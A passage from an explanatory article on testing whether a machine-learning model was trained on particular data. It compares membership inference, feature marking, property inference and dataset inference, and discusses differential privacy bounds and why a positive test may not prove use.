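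For an easier selfie, the curves might be centred on 5 and 4.8. If the company's model gives this selfie a probability of 0.993, which is about 5 on the curves' scale, the ratio is only 1.02. The model is more confident about this selfie than about the earlier one, but its confidence is almost no evidence of membership, because a model that had never trained on the selfie would be nearly as confident.

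When the two curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test based on the same number identifies more members at the same false positive rate. But the test takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. A small image classifier took them about six minutes to train, so 256 took about 26 hours, but few people could train 256 copies of a large commercial model. A version that needs less computation uses only models that never trained on the photo, and measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be for one of them. It identified at most 20% fewer members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

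### How well membership attacks perform

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR10 and 27.6% on CIFAR100 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the simple loss attack found essentially none. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that such figures are too optimistic. Many of the models in earlier evaluations were overfitted, meaning that they fitted their training examples much better than new ones. Companies have good reason to avoid this, since it tends to make models worse at their job. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on more carefully trained models and got these true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

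| How the model was trained | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier evaluation | 10.3% | 15.8% | 0.27% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 3.1% | – |
| With those measures, starting from a pretrained model | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.11% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so the attack hardly worked on traffic signs. On CIFAR10, the same changes raised the model's accuracy on new images from 93.6% to 97.0%, so a trainer who uses them to improve accuracy can make membership inference much harder without meaning to.

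The positive verdicts were also less trustworthy than they looked. An outside attacker has to set the threshold using shadow models, and it may not suit the target. For CIFAR10 models with the measures against overfitting, Jebreel and colleagues chose thresholds that should have given a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. At that rate, about 91% of positive verdicts would be correct if one in ten of the tested images were members, but only about 67% if one in a hundred were. When they repeated the procedure with different random choices, it often flagged different images.

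*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks and reaches a similar conclusion. Of 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset, only 16 kept a precision of at least 95% when members were realistically rare. Some of those 16 achieved perfect precision by identifying only one to three members.

Language models have been a difficult target, partly because training even one shadow model takes so much compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks failed because they were weak or because the task is hard. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models for each target. When the models saw each text once,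 as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70.

The attack worked, but not well. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. For many texts, changing the random seed, which controls the order of the training data, could reverse the attack's classification. These models are small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't establish how the largest ones behave.

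Attacks do better in some settings, such as on diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in missing words over several steps and so give an attacker more to measure. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an attack that exploits this found 15–40% of the members, depending on the kind of text, at a false positive rate of 1%, and 4–18% at a rate of 0.1%. Its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for attacks that ignored the step-by-step structure.

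### Why a repeated feature can be easier to detect

The questions differ partly because training reinforces features that examples share. If 50 of Taylor's selfies have the same mark, each one pushes the model towards linking the mark with the label "Taylor". The details unique to the beach selfie get no such reinforcement. Similarly, Salem and colleagues consider their game for a user's whole collection easier for the adversary than the game for a single record.

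Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model saw each text twice, but the true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not noticeably improve. The experiment repeated whole texts, while Taylor's selfies share only a mark, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

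The feature tester also has an advantage after training, because it can average over many photos to reduce noise, while a membership tester has only one example. Querying shifted or mirrored copies of that example helps considerably, but doesn't show how confident the model would have been without it. The membership tester needs shadow models to find that out, whereas the isotope test uses the external mark for comparison.

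Chaudhari and colleagues similarly combine a model's outputs on many examples with the property, and need at most four shadow models where earlier attacks needed hundreds or thousands. Their attack tested whether a property was present at all with accuracy above 95%. But their attacker first adds up to eight mislabelled examples to the training set, which Taylor couldn't do.

A test can miss a repeated mark, and a single example is sometimes easy to find. When 1% of a person's PubFig photos had a mark of the usual visibility, the isotope test never detected it. *SoK* (Niu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 membership attacks and found that they worked better when the examples in a dataset were further apart. An unusual photo may therefore be easy to detect on its own. A mark can make a photo unusual, and Chen and Pattabiraman's tool MembershipTracker uses marks this way to help membership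 inference.

### What differential privacy limits

A trainer can also put a mathematical limit on how much a model reveals. Differential privacy is a property of a training method: replacing one training example must not change the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed factor. A training method T has this property with parameter ε if

$$\Pr[T(S)\in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(S')\in Y]$$

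for all training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every set Y of possible models. The probabilities come from randomness in training, which usually includes deliberately added noise. A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome with a probability of 20% under one training set has a probability of at most about 22.1% under the other.

The limit on the membership game follows from this definition. Hold everything fixed except the coin and the randomness of training, and let Y be the set of models for which the adversary guesses "member". Let a be the true positive rate and b the false positive rate. The two possible training sets differ in one example, so a ≤ e^ε b. The definition also applies with the training sets swapped and to the models outside Y, which gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a). Rearranging the two inequalities gives

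$$a-b \le (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,b \qquad\text{and}\qquad a-b \le (e^{\varepsilon}-1)(1-a)$$

Adding them gives 2(a − b) ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − (a − b)), and solving for the advantage a − b gives

$$a-b \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

The bound stays the same after averaging over the choices that were held fixed. Salem and colleagues give a slightly more general form, which they credit to earlier work by Humphries and colleagues. An older bound by Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, is about twice as high for small ε. At ε = 1, the newer bound is 0.46, while the older one is 1.72, which is too high to be useful because an advantage can never exceed 1.

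In the feature game, the two possible training sets differ in k examples. The challenger could turn one set into the other by replacing a single example at a time, and each replacement changes the probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε. After k replacements the factor is at most e^{kε}, so the same derivation gives

$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{k\varepsilon}+1}$$

With ε = 0.1, the limits are:

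| Examples with the feature (k) | kε | Highest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.99 |

Fifty marked images is a realistic number, since CIFAR100 has 500 training images per label and Wenger and colleagues often marked 10% of them. So even if a guarantee almost rules out membership inference for any one of those images, we can conclude very little from it about whether someone could detect their shared mark.

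The 0.99 is an upper bound, not a measured success rate. This guarantee doesn't rule out a nearly perfect feature test, but such a test may not exist. The noise that hides individual examples could also hide the mark, and the isotope experiments didn't test this. The bound is also much lower for a tester who needs a low false positive rate. The true positive rate can be at most e^{kε} times the false positive rate, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% it can't exceed about 0.11% for one example or 15% for fifty.

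*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, by Abascal, Wu and colleagues, formally defines differential privacy by comparing datasets that differ in one training example. People often say that differential privacy protects individuals, and the paper introduces it as a bound on the influence of any single individual. That description matches the formal definition only if each person supplies one example, and Taylor may supply dozens. The paper also warns that a company may apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes a model, in which case the guarantee may fail for someone whose data was also in the earlier training set.

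A trainer can extend the guarantee from single examples to whole people by using a stricter definition of differential privacy, which compares datasets that differ in all of one person's data. With ε = 0.1, the 0.05 limit then applies to all of Taylor's selfies together, and so to a mark that only Taylor uses. It would not apply to a feature that many people share. If fifty people had used the same photo filter, the limit for detecting the filter would again be 0.99.

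## How does it differ from inferring proportions or testing for a whole dataset?

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 photos, including five of the 100 marked selfies that Taylor has posted. The mark appears in 0.05% of the photos, and property inference tries to estimate shares like this. A feature test checks only whether the share is above zero, so it should return "yes". Dataset inference is meant to determine whether the company used Taylor's collection of 100 selfies, but the answer is unclear when it used five of them. The three questions are easy to confuse because they all concern groups of examples and researchers answer them with similar tools.

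### Guessing a proportion

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a company could use property inference on a competitor's model to learn about the competitor's customers, then adjust its own advertising. An auditor could use the same technique to check whether a training set under-represents some group.

Salem and colleagues, following Suri and Evans, describe property inference as a game with two sources of data, such as one in which 30% of the records describe women and one in which 50% do. The adversary knows both sources.

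1. The challenger secretly flips a fair coin to choose a source.
2. The challenger draws all n training examples from that source and trains a model on them.
3. The adversary receives the model and guesses which source the challenger used.

In the membership game, the coin determines whether one example is in the training set. Here it affects the whole training set, and the adversary has no particular example to ask about.

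An adversary can guess the source correctly and still be wrong about the training set. Suppose Taylor's mark appears in 0.05% of the photos in one source and in none of the photos in the other. If the challenger draws 1,000 photos from the source with marks, there is about a 61% chance that none has the mark. An adversary who then names the right source would be wrong to conclude that the training set held a marked photo. Chaudhari and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the property's share in the training set itself.

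The inferred property doesn't have to be related to the model's task. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) trained spam filters on Enron emails and inferred whether emails with a negative tone were common or rare in the training data, although tone was neither an input nor a label. They also inferred how common a random yes-or-no attribute was after adding it to each email. Their accuracy was above 90%, but the attacker had to supply about 10% of the training data. An earlier attack that inspected the model's parameters without adding any data did barely better than guessing on the random attribute.

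Poisoning, which means adding data to a training set to influence the model, makes estimates of a proportion much more accurate. In one census dataset that Chaudhari and colleagues used, 3.0% of the records described people in the construction industry. Their method estimated the share at 32.6% without poisoning, and at 3.1% when poisoned records made up 1% of the training set.

### Resisting one attack but not another

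Salem and colleagues prove that a training method can resist membership inference and still reveal proportions. Their proof uses a "model" that is only a total, such as the number of women among 10,000 training records. An adversary who wants to know whether one woman's record was included learns almost nothing from the total, because one record changes it by at most 1, while random sampling typically shifts it by about 50. The adversary's advantage in the membership game is at most about 1/√n, or 0.01 here. But if women make up 40% of one source and 60% of another, the total will be close to either 4,000 or 6,000, so the adversary can tell which source the data came from.

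They also prove the converse, that a method can resist property inference but be vulnerable to membership inference. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients, and a trainer publishes one hospital's records, without the hospital's name, as the "model". Anyone can look up a patient's record, so membership inference succeeds almost every time. But nobody can infer which hospital supplied the data, because the two hospitals' records would look much the same.

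These theorems concern distributions, so they don't automatically apply to a feature test, where the two possible training sets differ in only k records. The proof with the total works because moving from 40% to 60% changes about 2,000 of the 10,000 records, but Taylor might have only ten marked selfies. Suppose a model reveals only the number of outdoor photos in its training set, and that all ten selfies are outdoor shots, as are half of the other photos. Replacing ten ordinary photos with the selfies raises the expected total by 5, which is too small a change to detect reliably when the total usually varies by about 50. Someone could therefore use this model to infer the proportion of outdoor photos, but couldn't reliably detect Taylor's mark.

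The hospital example applies here. If a training method removed the mark from Taylor's selfies and the model then memorised them, membership inference would succeed, but a feature test would have nothing to detect.

The number of records also matters for differential privacy. Salem and colleagues prove that differential privacy doesn't prevent property inference, again using a total, but with random noise added. A suitable kind of noise protects a single record with ε = 0.1 while shifting the total by about 10 on average, which barely hides the difference between 4,000 and 6,000. Salem and colleagues also cite evidence from more realistic models. Ateniese and colleagues found that a differentially private classifier of network traffic still revealed the presence of Google traffic in its training data, although they compared only two trained models. Suri and colleagues later gave a more convincing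 demonstration with neural networks. Differential privacy does help for a small number of records, as the bound on the feature game shows.

A membership test can also turn into property inference without anyone noticing. Salem and colleagues analyse a game in which the members come from one source and the non-members from another, such as the emails of two companies. An adversary can win by working out which company's emails the model trained on, without any evidence about a particular email. They prove that the advantage in this game is at most the sum of the best advantage in an ordinary membership game and the best advantage in guessing the source.

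### Asking whether a person took part

Subject-level inference is the task of determining whether a given person contributed any data. In Salem and colleagues' version, the training set combines data from several people, each with their own distribution, meaning the kinds of photo they tend to produce. A coin flip decides whether the target is one of these people or someone else takes the target's place. The adversary knows the target's distribution but has none of the photos the target may have contributed.

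This has the form of property inference, but the two possible mixtures of people differ only in whether the target took part. A correct guess therefore reveals the same kind of fact as a membership test.

Taylor could try a subject-level test with new selfies that resemble the posted ones. The result would depend on how distinctive Taylor's photos are. If Taylor had an identical twin with similar habits, their photos would come from nearly the same distribution, and the test could not tell which twin had contributed. A mark that only Taylor used would distinguish the twins. But people can also share a feature. If a thousand people apply the same photo filter, detecting the filter reveals very little about whether any one of them contributed.

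### Finding a property that nobody marked

The property existence test of Chaudhari and colleagues is the closest equivalent to a feature test for unmarked data. They tried it on models that predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They tested for three properties, which were having Germany as one's native country, working in protective services and being of Cuban origin. In each case, the tester had to distinguish models trained on no records with the property from models trained on data in which such records made up between 0.05% and 0.20%.

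For the German records, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a few records of people from Germany, gives them the wrong label and slips them into the training data. If most people from Germany in the data are low earners, the attacker labels these low earners as high earners.
2. The attacker trains up to four shadow models on data that includes other records of people from Germany, and up to four on data that doesn't. Both groups also train on the mislabelled records.
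3. The attacker queries the shadow models with many records of people from Germany, and finds the threshold that best separates the outputs of the two groups.
4. The attacker queries the target model with similar records and goes by which side of the threshold most of the outputs fall on.

The mislabelled records have much more influence when the training set contains no genuine ones. Suppose the attacker adds eight mislabelled records to a training set that already holds 20 correctly labelled records of low earners from Germany. The correct labels outnumber the false ones, so the model should still usually predict a low income for such people. Without those 20 records, the model's only examples of people from Germany are the eight mislabelled ones, so it is much more likely to predict a high income.

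Without poisoning, the test was right 29% to 62% of the time, depending on the property and other details, compared with 50% for guessing. With eight poisoned records, its accuracy reached 95% for all three properties.

The poisoned records themselves have the property, so after the attack the training set always contains some data with it. The test therefore determines whether anyone else's data has the property. Taylor's marked selfies, by contrast, are the data whose use Taylor wants to prove.

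The poor results without poisoning suggest that an unmarked, rare property can be very hard to detect. However, the networks were small and trained on tables of census data, and a striking natural feature in a photo, such as the pink background behind Tony Blair, may be easier to detect. In the census experiments, the test worked only if the tester intervened before training, as Taylor does.

### Testing a known collection

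Dataset inference suits someone who already has a collection, such as a novelist who suspects that a language model trained on a published book. A membership test on one paragraph is usually too weak to be useful. Maini and colleagues therefore pool the evidence from many passages:

1. **Score each example.** The tester takes passages from the book, along with similar passages that the model cannot have trained on, such as unpublished drafts. The tester runs 52 membership tests on every passage. One uses the model's loss, for instance, and others measure how the loss changes when the tester adds typos or replaces words with synonyms.
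2. **Combine the scores.** Using some of the passages, the tester finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the book from the drafts. The weights have to be learned afresh for each collection, because a test that works on one kind of text often fails on another.
3. **Compare with held-out data.** The tester applies the weighted sum to the remaining passages, and uses a t-test to check whether the book's passages look more like training data on average than the drafts do.

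The tester has to use different passages in the last two steps. With 52 scores, some weighted sum will separate almost any two sets of passages by chance, but that sum is unlikely to separate new passages too.

As in the isotope test, a large sample can reveal a shift too small to see in one example. If training on a passage shifts its combined score by a tenth of a standard deviation, comparing 100 passages from the book with 100 from the drafts would give a p-value of about 0.24, while 1,000 of each would give about 0.013.

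Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data is public. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, 1,000 texts were enough to get a p-value below 0.1 on all 20 parts of the training collection, and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The method worked better on larger models and on models whose training data contained duplicates, probably because both memorise more.

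The method needs access to the model's loss. The held-out passages must also be private and come from the same source as the suspect ones. If the sources differ, the test could detect that difference and give a false positive. A novelist with old drafts may have suitable passages, but many people do not.

The novelist has to submit the book itself, whereas Taylor can run the isotope test without the original selfies. But dataset inference doesn't require the data to be marked, so it can work for data that someone published long before suspecting anything.

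### Collections of images and sound

Pooling evidence across examples has also worked where tests on single examples nearly failed. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best existing membership attack found at most 5.6% of the training images in any of the eight models they tested. By combining such attacks with new measurements, they could identify a collection as training data with more than 99% confidence from as few as 70 images. For one measurement, they replaced the most influential parts of an image's internal representation with noise and checked how well the model restored them, which should be easier for training images.

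For audio, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, measured how many samples dataset inference needed for an average p-value of at most 0.01:

| Model | Training data | Best AUC for a single sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 | 300 |
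| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 20 |

Membership tests on single samples performed close to chance for every model except TANGO, which had a much smaller training set and may have overfitted. Dataset inference succeeded on all four models, but Proboszcz and colleagues acknowledge that for most of them it needed more samples than an individual artist is likely to have. A media company could more easily supply several hundred.

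Better scores for single examples could reduce these numbers. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) get more evidence from each example by repeatedly feeding a model's output back into it. The outputs tend to stay close to the starting example if the model trained on it, and drift away otherwise. When Łapacz and Pawlak removed 60% of an image before starting, the model tended to restore the original if it had trained on it, and otherwise produced a different image of the same kind of object. Adding measurements of this drift to existing membership attacks raised the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% in 118 of 122 combinations of attack and model. The same measurements can be used in dataset inference.

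### When the trainer used only part of the collection

Commercial language models often return only text, which rules out any method that needs the loss. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of dataset inference that works from text alone, for collections of questions and answers that developers use for fine-tuning. The tester takes five open models that have never trained on the collection and fine-tunes a copy of each on all of it. The tester then selects the questions on which fine-tuning moved every model's answer much closer to the collection's answer.

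One such question was "What is a verb?" The collection's answer mentions a dog going on a bike ride with a human. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a textbook definition before fine-tuning on the collection and mentioned the dog afterwards. The tester asks the suspect model the selected questions and checks whether its answers are closer to those of the fine-tuned copies or the originals. If they are closer to the fine-tuned copies on most questions, the tester concludes that the suspect model was trained on the collection.

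In the main experiment, for each of four collections, Zhou and colleagues correctly classified 20 models that had trained on it and 20 that hadn't. They then retrained ten of the models for each collection on random parts of it. With 75% of the examples, the test missed one of the ten models for two of the collections. With 50%, it missed at least one model for every collection, and three of the ten for two of them.

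Zhou and colleagues argue that such cases may fall outside dataset inference. If a developer uses a single example, they say, it is hard to claim that the developer used the dataset, and a membership test would be more suitable. That position is reasonable for dataset inference, but a feature test addresses a different question. The answer to the feature question is "yes" whether the company used five, fifty or all 100 of Taylor's marked selfies.

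Partial use also weakens tests that average scores. If a trainer used half of a collection, the average shift halves, so the tester needs about four times as many examples for equally strong evidence. If the trainer used 5%, the tester needs about 400 times as many. A strong signal can still be detected after some dilution, and Dubiński and colleagues report that their image test works when only part of a collection was in the training set.

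The isotope test isn't diluted in this way, because Taylor doesn't submit the selfies and so the test never averages over the unused ones. Its success depends on the share of the images labelled "Taylor" that have the mark. If the company used a random half of everything Taylor posted, marked and unmarked, that share would stay about the same. The test might become less reliable with fewer photos, but it wouldn't lose half of its evidence.

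### Whom can these tests harm?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that property inference poses little threat to individuals because it reveals only general facts about a training set. For example, it might reveal that an image generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men. This could embarrass the company, but it reveals nothing private about any particular man in the pictures.

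Chase and colleagues consider property inference a serious threat, but their examples concern organisations. If a company trains a spam filter on internal emails, outsiders might infer that the emails turned negative near the end of a financial quarter, which could mean the company is doing badly. A fraud detector might reveal how many transactions of each type a bank handles. Both positions can be right, because protecting personal privacy is different from protecting business secrets.

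Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for training data that describes only one person or a few people. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and share the resulting updates to a common model. If one phone's training data consists of its owner's health measurements, a property of that dataset is also a fact about the owner. A feature test can be revealing for the same reason when the feature belongs to only one person.

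Membership inference raises a similar issue when the attacker knows only part of a record. In Domingo-Ferrer's example, Alice wants to know whether data about her neighbour Neil was used to train a model. Suppose she knows his age, job and postcode, and finds a matching record in the training set. She has in effect run a feature test, with those three details as the feature. The record might belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny it is his. Domingo-Ferrer argues that Alice can be certain only if the training set covers the whole population, in which case Neil's membership was never a secret. To learn Neil's income from the match, she also needs all the matching records to have similar incomes.

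This argument is too strong if Alice knows that nobody else fits the description. If Neil is the only dentist in his postcode, a matching record is almost certainly his, even if the training set covers a small fraction of the population. The argument is also weaker when the attacker holds a complete example, as in the standard membership game. Two people are very unlikely to have taken exactly the same photo, even though many may share Neil's age and job.

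## When does a positive result show that the data was used?

A positive result is convincing only if the test would rarely be positive for a model trained without the data. Researchers who train the models themselves can measure this false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can measure it for a large commercial model. They conclude that membership inference can't provide a "training data proof", meaning evidence that should convince a third party such as a judge.

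### The model that nobody can train

Suppose Taylor accuses a company of training on a particular selfie. To define a false accusation, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the company collected a dataset containing the selfie, then tossed a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the company deleted it. The false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x)\in S\right]$$

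where D₀ is the dataset without the selfie x, f is a model trained on D₀, T(f, x) is the test's score and S is the range of scores that count as positive. The selfie is fixed, and the probability is over repeated training runs.

To estimate this rate, Taylor would have to train the company's model many times without the selfie. But Taylor doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method, and even someone who knew both could rarely afford to retrain a large model.

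The false positive rate for an example is how often the test would be positive on models trained without it. Testers often estimate this rate by running the test on other examples that the model certainly never trained on, but that varies the example and keeps the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case where the estimate is wrong. Suppose that half of the models trained without a certain photo have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every other unused photo always has a loss of 1. A tester who treats any loss below 0.5 as a positive would find no false positives among the other photos, even though the false positive rate for the photo in question is 50%.

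Zhang and colleagues still accept membership inference for evaluating privacy defences and auditing differential privacy, where researchers control the training process and can run it with and without a given example.

### Comparison data from another period

The comparison examples may differ from the suspect ones in ways unrelated to training. Testers of language models often use text written after the model's training data was collected, since the model can't have trained on it. But newer text mentions newer events, which alone may make it harder for the model to predict.

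Maini and colleagues demonstrated this with a membership test that looks at the least predictable words in a passage. They compared Wikipedia text from before 2023 with text from after 2023. The Pythia models had not trained on either set, yet the test picked out the older text as "members" with an AUC of about 0.7. For used and unused Wikipedia text from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5.

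A tester can reduce the problem by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date. One study that Zhang and colleagues discuss used scientific papers from the months on either side of a model's cutoff, and simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart. But this approach works only for recent data, and it may miss real use. If the developer had collected the scientific papers a year before the official cutoff, none of the suspected papers would be in the training set, even if thousands of older ones were.

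### Unpublished drafts and the effects of publication

For dataset inference, the comparison data might be a novelist's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished text tends to be more polished than its drafts, so it might be more predictable to a model that never trained on it. They also object that publishing a text can change what other people write, and their writing can end up in the training set.

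Their example assumes that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". Suppose a developer removes every excerpt of the books and trains only on sources such as Wikipedia. The model will still assign the published text a higher probability than a copy that uses "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require a second model, trained on an internet where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead. Similarly, some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from reviews.

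Even a random split of one writer's work can cause false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450. They then ran dataset inference using one group of the remaining posts as the suspect set and another as the held-out data. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the suspect set, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

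Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so the two groups differ slightly. The gap tended to grow as they took more passages from each post. Part of the reason is probably statistical, because a t-test counts 25 passages from one post as independent even though they share a topic, and so overstates how much the groups differ.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found similar errors with benchmarks, the question sets developers use to compare models. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. Dataset inference correctly detected the training questions of one benchmark, GSM8K. But it also flagged the training questions of two others, MMLU and DROP, for all three sizes, although OLMo 2 had not trained on them. As a possible explanation, Zarzecki and colleagues suggest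 that a benchmark's training and test questions may differ in difficulty or style. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that its method can mistake a distinctive style for a sign of training.

### Synthetic held-out data

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the comparison text, so that a writer wouldn't need suitable drafts:

1. Cut the suspect texts into short passages, and fine-tune a language model on some of them.
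2. Split each remaining passage in two, and have the fine-tuned model write a new ending for the first half. The real endings are the suspect data, and the new ones are the held-out data.
3. Train one classifier to distinguish real endings from synthetic ones by their text alone.
4. Train another that also uses the suspect model's membership scores for each ending.
5. Test whether the second classifier separates the endings better than the first.

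The last three steps are necessary because synthetic text is never quite like the original. If adding the membership scores separates real endings from synthetic ones better than the text alone does, the suspect model probably trained on the real ones. Without this correction, the test gave p-values below 0.001 for both used and unused data.

On the blog posts, the corrected method gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts that the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts that it hadn't. At a threshold of 0.05, it also classified used and unused text correctly for all 16 parts of Pythia's training collection that Zhao and colleagues tested. They state that every p-value for unused text was above 0.1, but their table has four between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

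The method also needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues tried it on four parts of the same collection and four sizes of Pythia, first with a generator trained on about 2,000 documents, then with one trained on nearly all the available text:

| | Small generator training set | Large generator training set |
|---|---|---|
| Used data correctly detected | 0 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Unused data wrongly flagged | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

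With the small training set, the synthetic endings were easy to recognise from the text alone, so the membership scores could add little. The larger set removed the false positives, but the test still missed more than half of the used data. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. Even so, a novelist with a few books has an amount of text closer to the small set than to the larger one.

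### Membership as a causal question

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats these problems as familiar ones from medical research. Including an example in the training set is like giving a patient a treatment, and the model's membership score for the example is the outcome. The causal effect of inclusion is the difference between the score with the example in training and the score without it. Nobody can observe both scores for the same model, just as nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

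Even and colleagues distinguish three ways of evaluating an attack. The most reliable is to train a new model for each example and decide at random whether to include that example in the training data, which is equivalent to a randomised trial. Training one model and randomly including or excluding each of many examples takes less computation. However, the examples then affect one another's scores because they all shape the same model, much as vaccinating some people protects others. Even and colleagues prove that this interference becomes negligible if no single example changes the model much.

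The third way is to take a finished model and compare known members with known non-members. This is an observational study, and differences between the groups can be mistaken for effects of training. To correct for that, Even and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability π(x) that an example x is a member, judging only by its content. They then estimate the average effect as

$$\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{members}} Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{non-members}} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{1-\pi(x_i)}\,Y_i$$

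where Yᵢ is the membership score of example i and n₁ is the number of members. Non-members that resemble members count for more.

Suppose 80 of 100 members are formal texts and 20 are informal, while the 100 non-members have the opposite mix. Formal texts score 0.7 and informal ones 0.3, whether or not the model trained on them. The members then average 0.62 and the non-members 0.38, so the attack seems to work. The correction gives each formal non-member a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each informal one a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This raises the non-members' weighted average to 0.62, and the difference disappears.

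In one experiment, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, and used titles from Trump's second term as non-members. The attack's AUC was above 0.95 before the correction and about 0.6 after it. The corrected AUC closely matched that of a fair comparison, which used randomly held-out Biden-era titles as non-members.

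The correction requires some non-members that resemble each kind of member, since otherwise there is nothing to reweight. It also requires a set of known members, which Taylor doesn't have. Most importantly, it measures how well an attack works on average. The effect of including one particular example can't be identified, as Even and colleagues acknowledge, so their method makes evaluations of attacks more accurate but doesn't prove that a company used Taylor's selfie.

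*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to identify a set of training examples, rather than test one example at a time, while limiting the share that are wrongly identified. That could support a claim about a large collection, but if 5% of the set is wrong, any given text in it might be there by mistake.

### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is data extraction, in which a tester gets a model to reproduce a long passage of the suspect text. If the tester tries |P| prompts and there are |U| plausible, equally likely continuations, the false positive rate is at most roughly |P|/|U|. With 1,000 prompts and a trillion continuations, this bound is one in a billion. The continuation has to be hard to guess, so getting "5 6 7 8" from the prompt "1 2 3 4" doesn't show that the model was trained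 on the text. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but for a long and unusual passage the number is clearly enormous. Taylor cannot use extraction because a face classifier outputs only labels and probabilities.

The second is a canary, a meaningless piece of data that the owner chooses at random and plants before publication. A news site could hide a random string in each article's web page. The owner later ranks the planted string among all the strings that the random choice could have produced, according to how familiar each one is to the model. If there are N candidates and the owner claims use only when the planted string is in the top k, then

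$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

If the owner's choice doesn't affect the model, the model's ranking of the N candidates is fixed, and only k of them can be in the top k. A random choice therefore lands on one of those with probability at most k/N. The model doesn't need to be retrained, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice rather than from training.

The third is a watermark, where the owner uses a random key to favour certain words throughout a text. Zhang and colleagues regard the key as a kind of canary spread over the text.

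### What the isotope test leaves to chance

This paragraph applies Zhang and colleagues' argument to isotopes, which they don't discuss. In the isotope test, the t-test accounts for chance in the choice of celebrity photos, but it compares only one pair of marks, Taylor's and the external one. A low p-value is good evidence that the two marks affect this model differently, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference.

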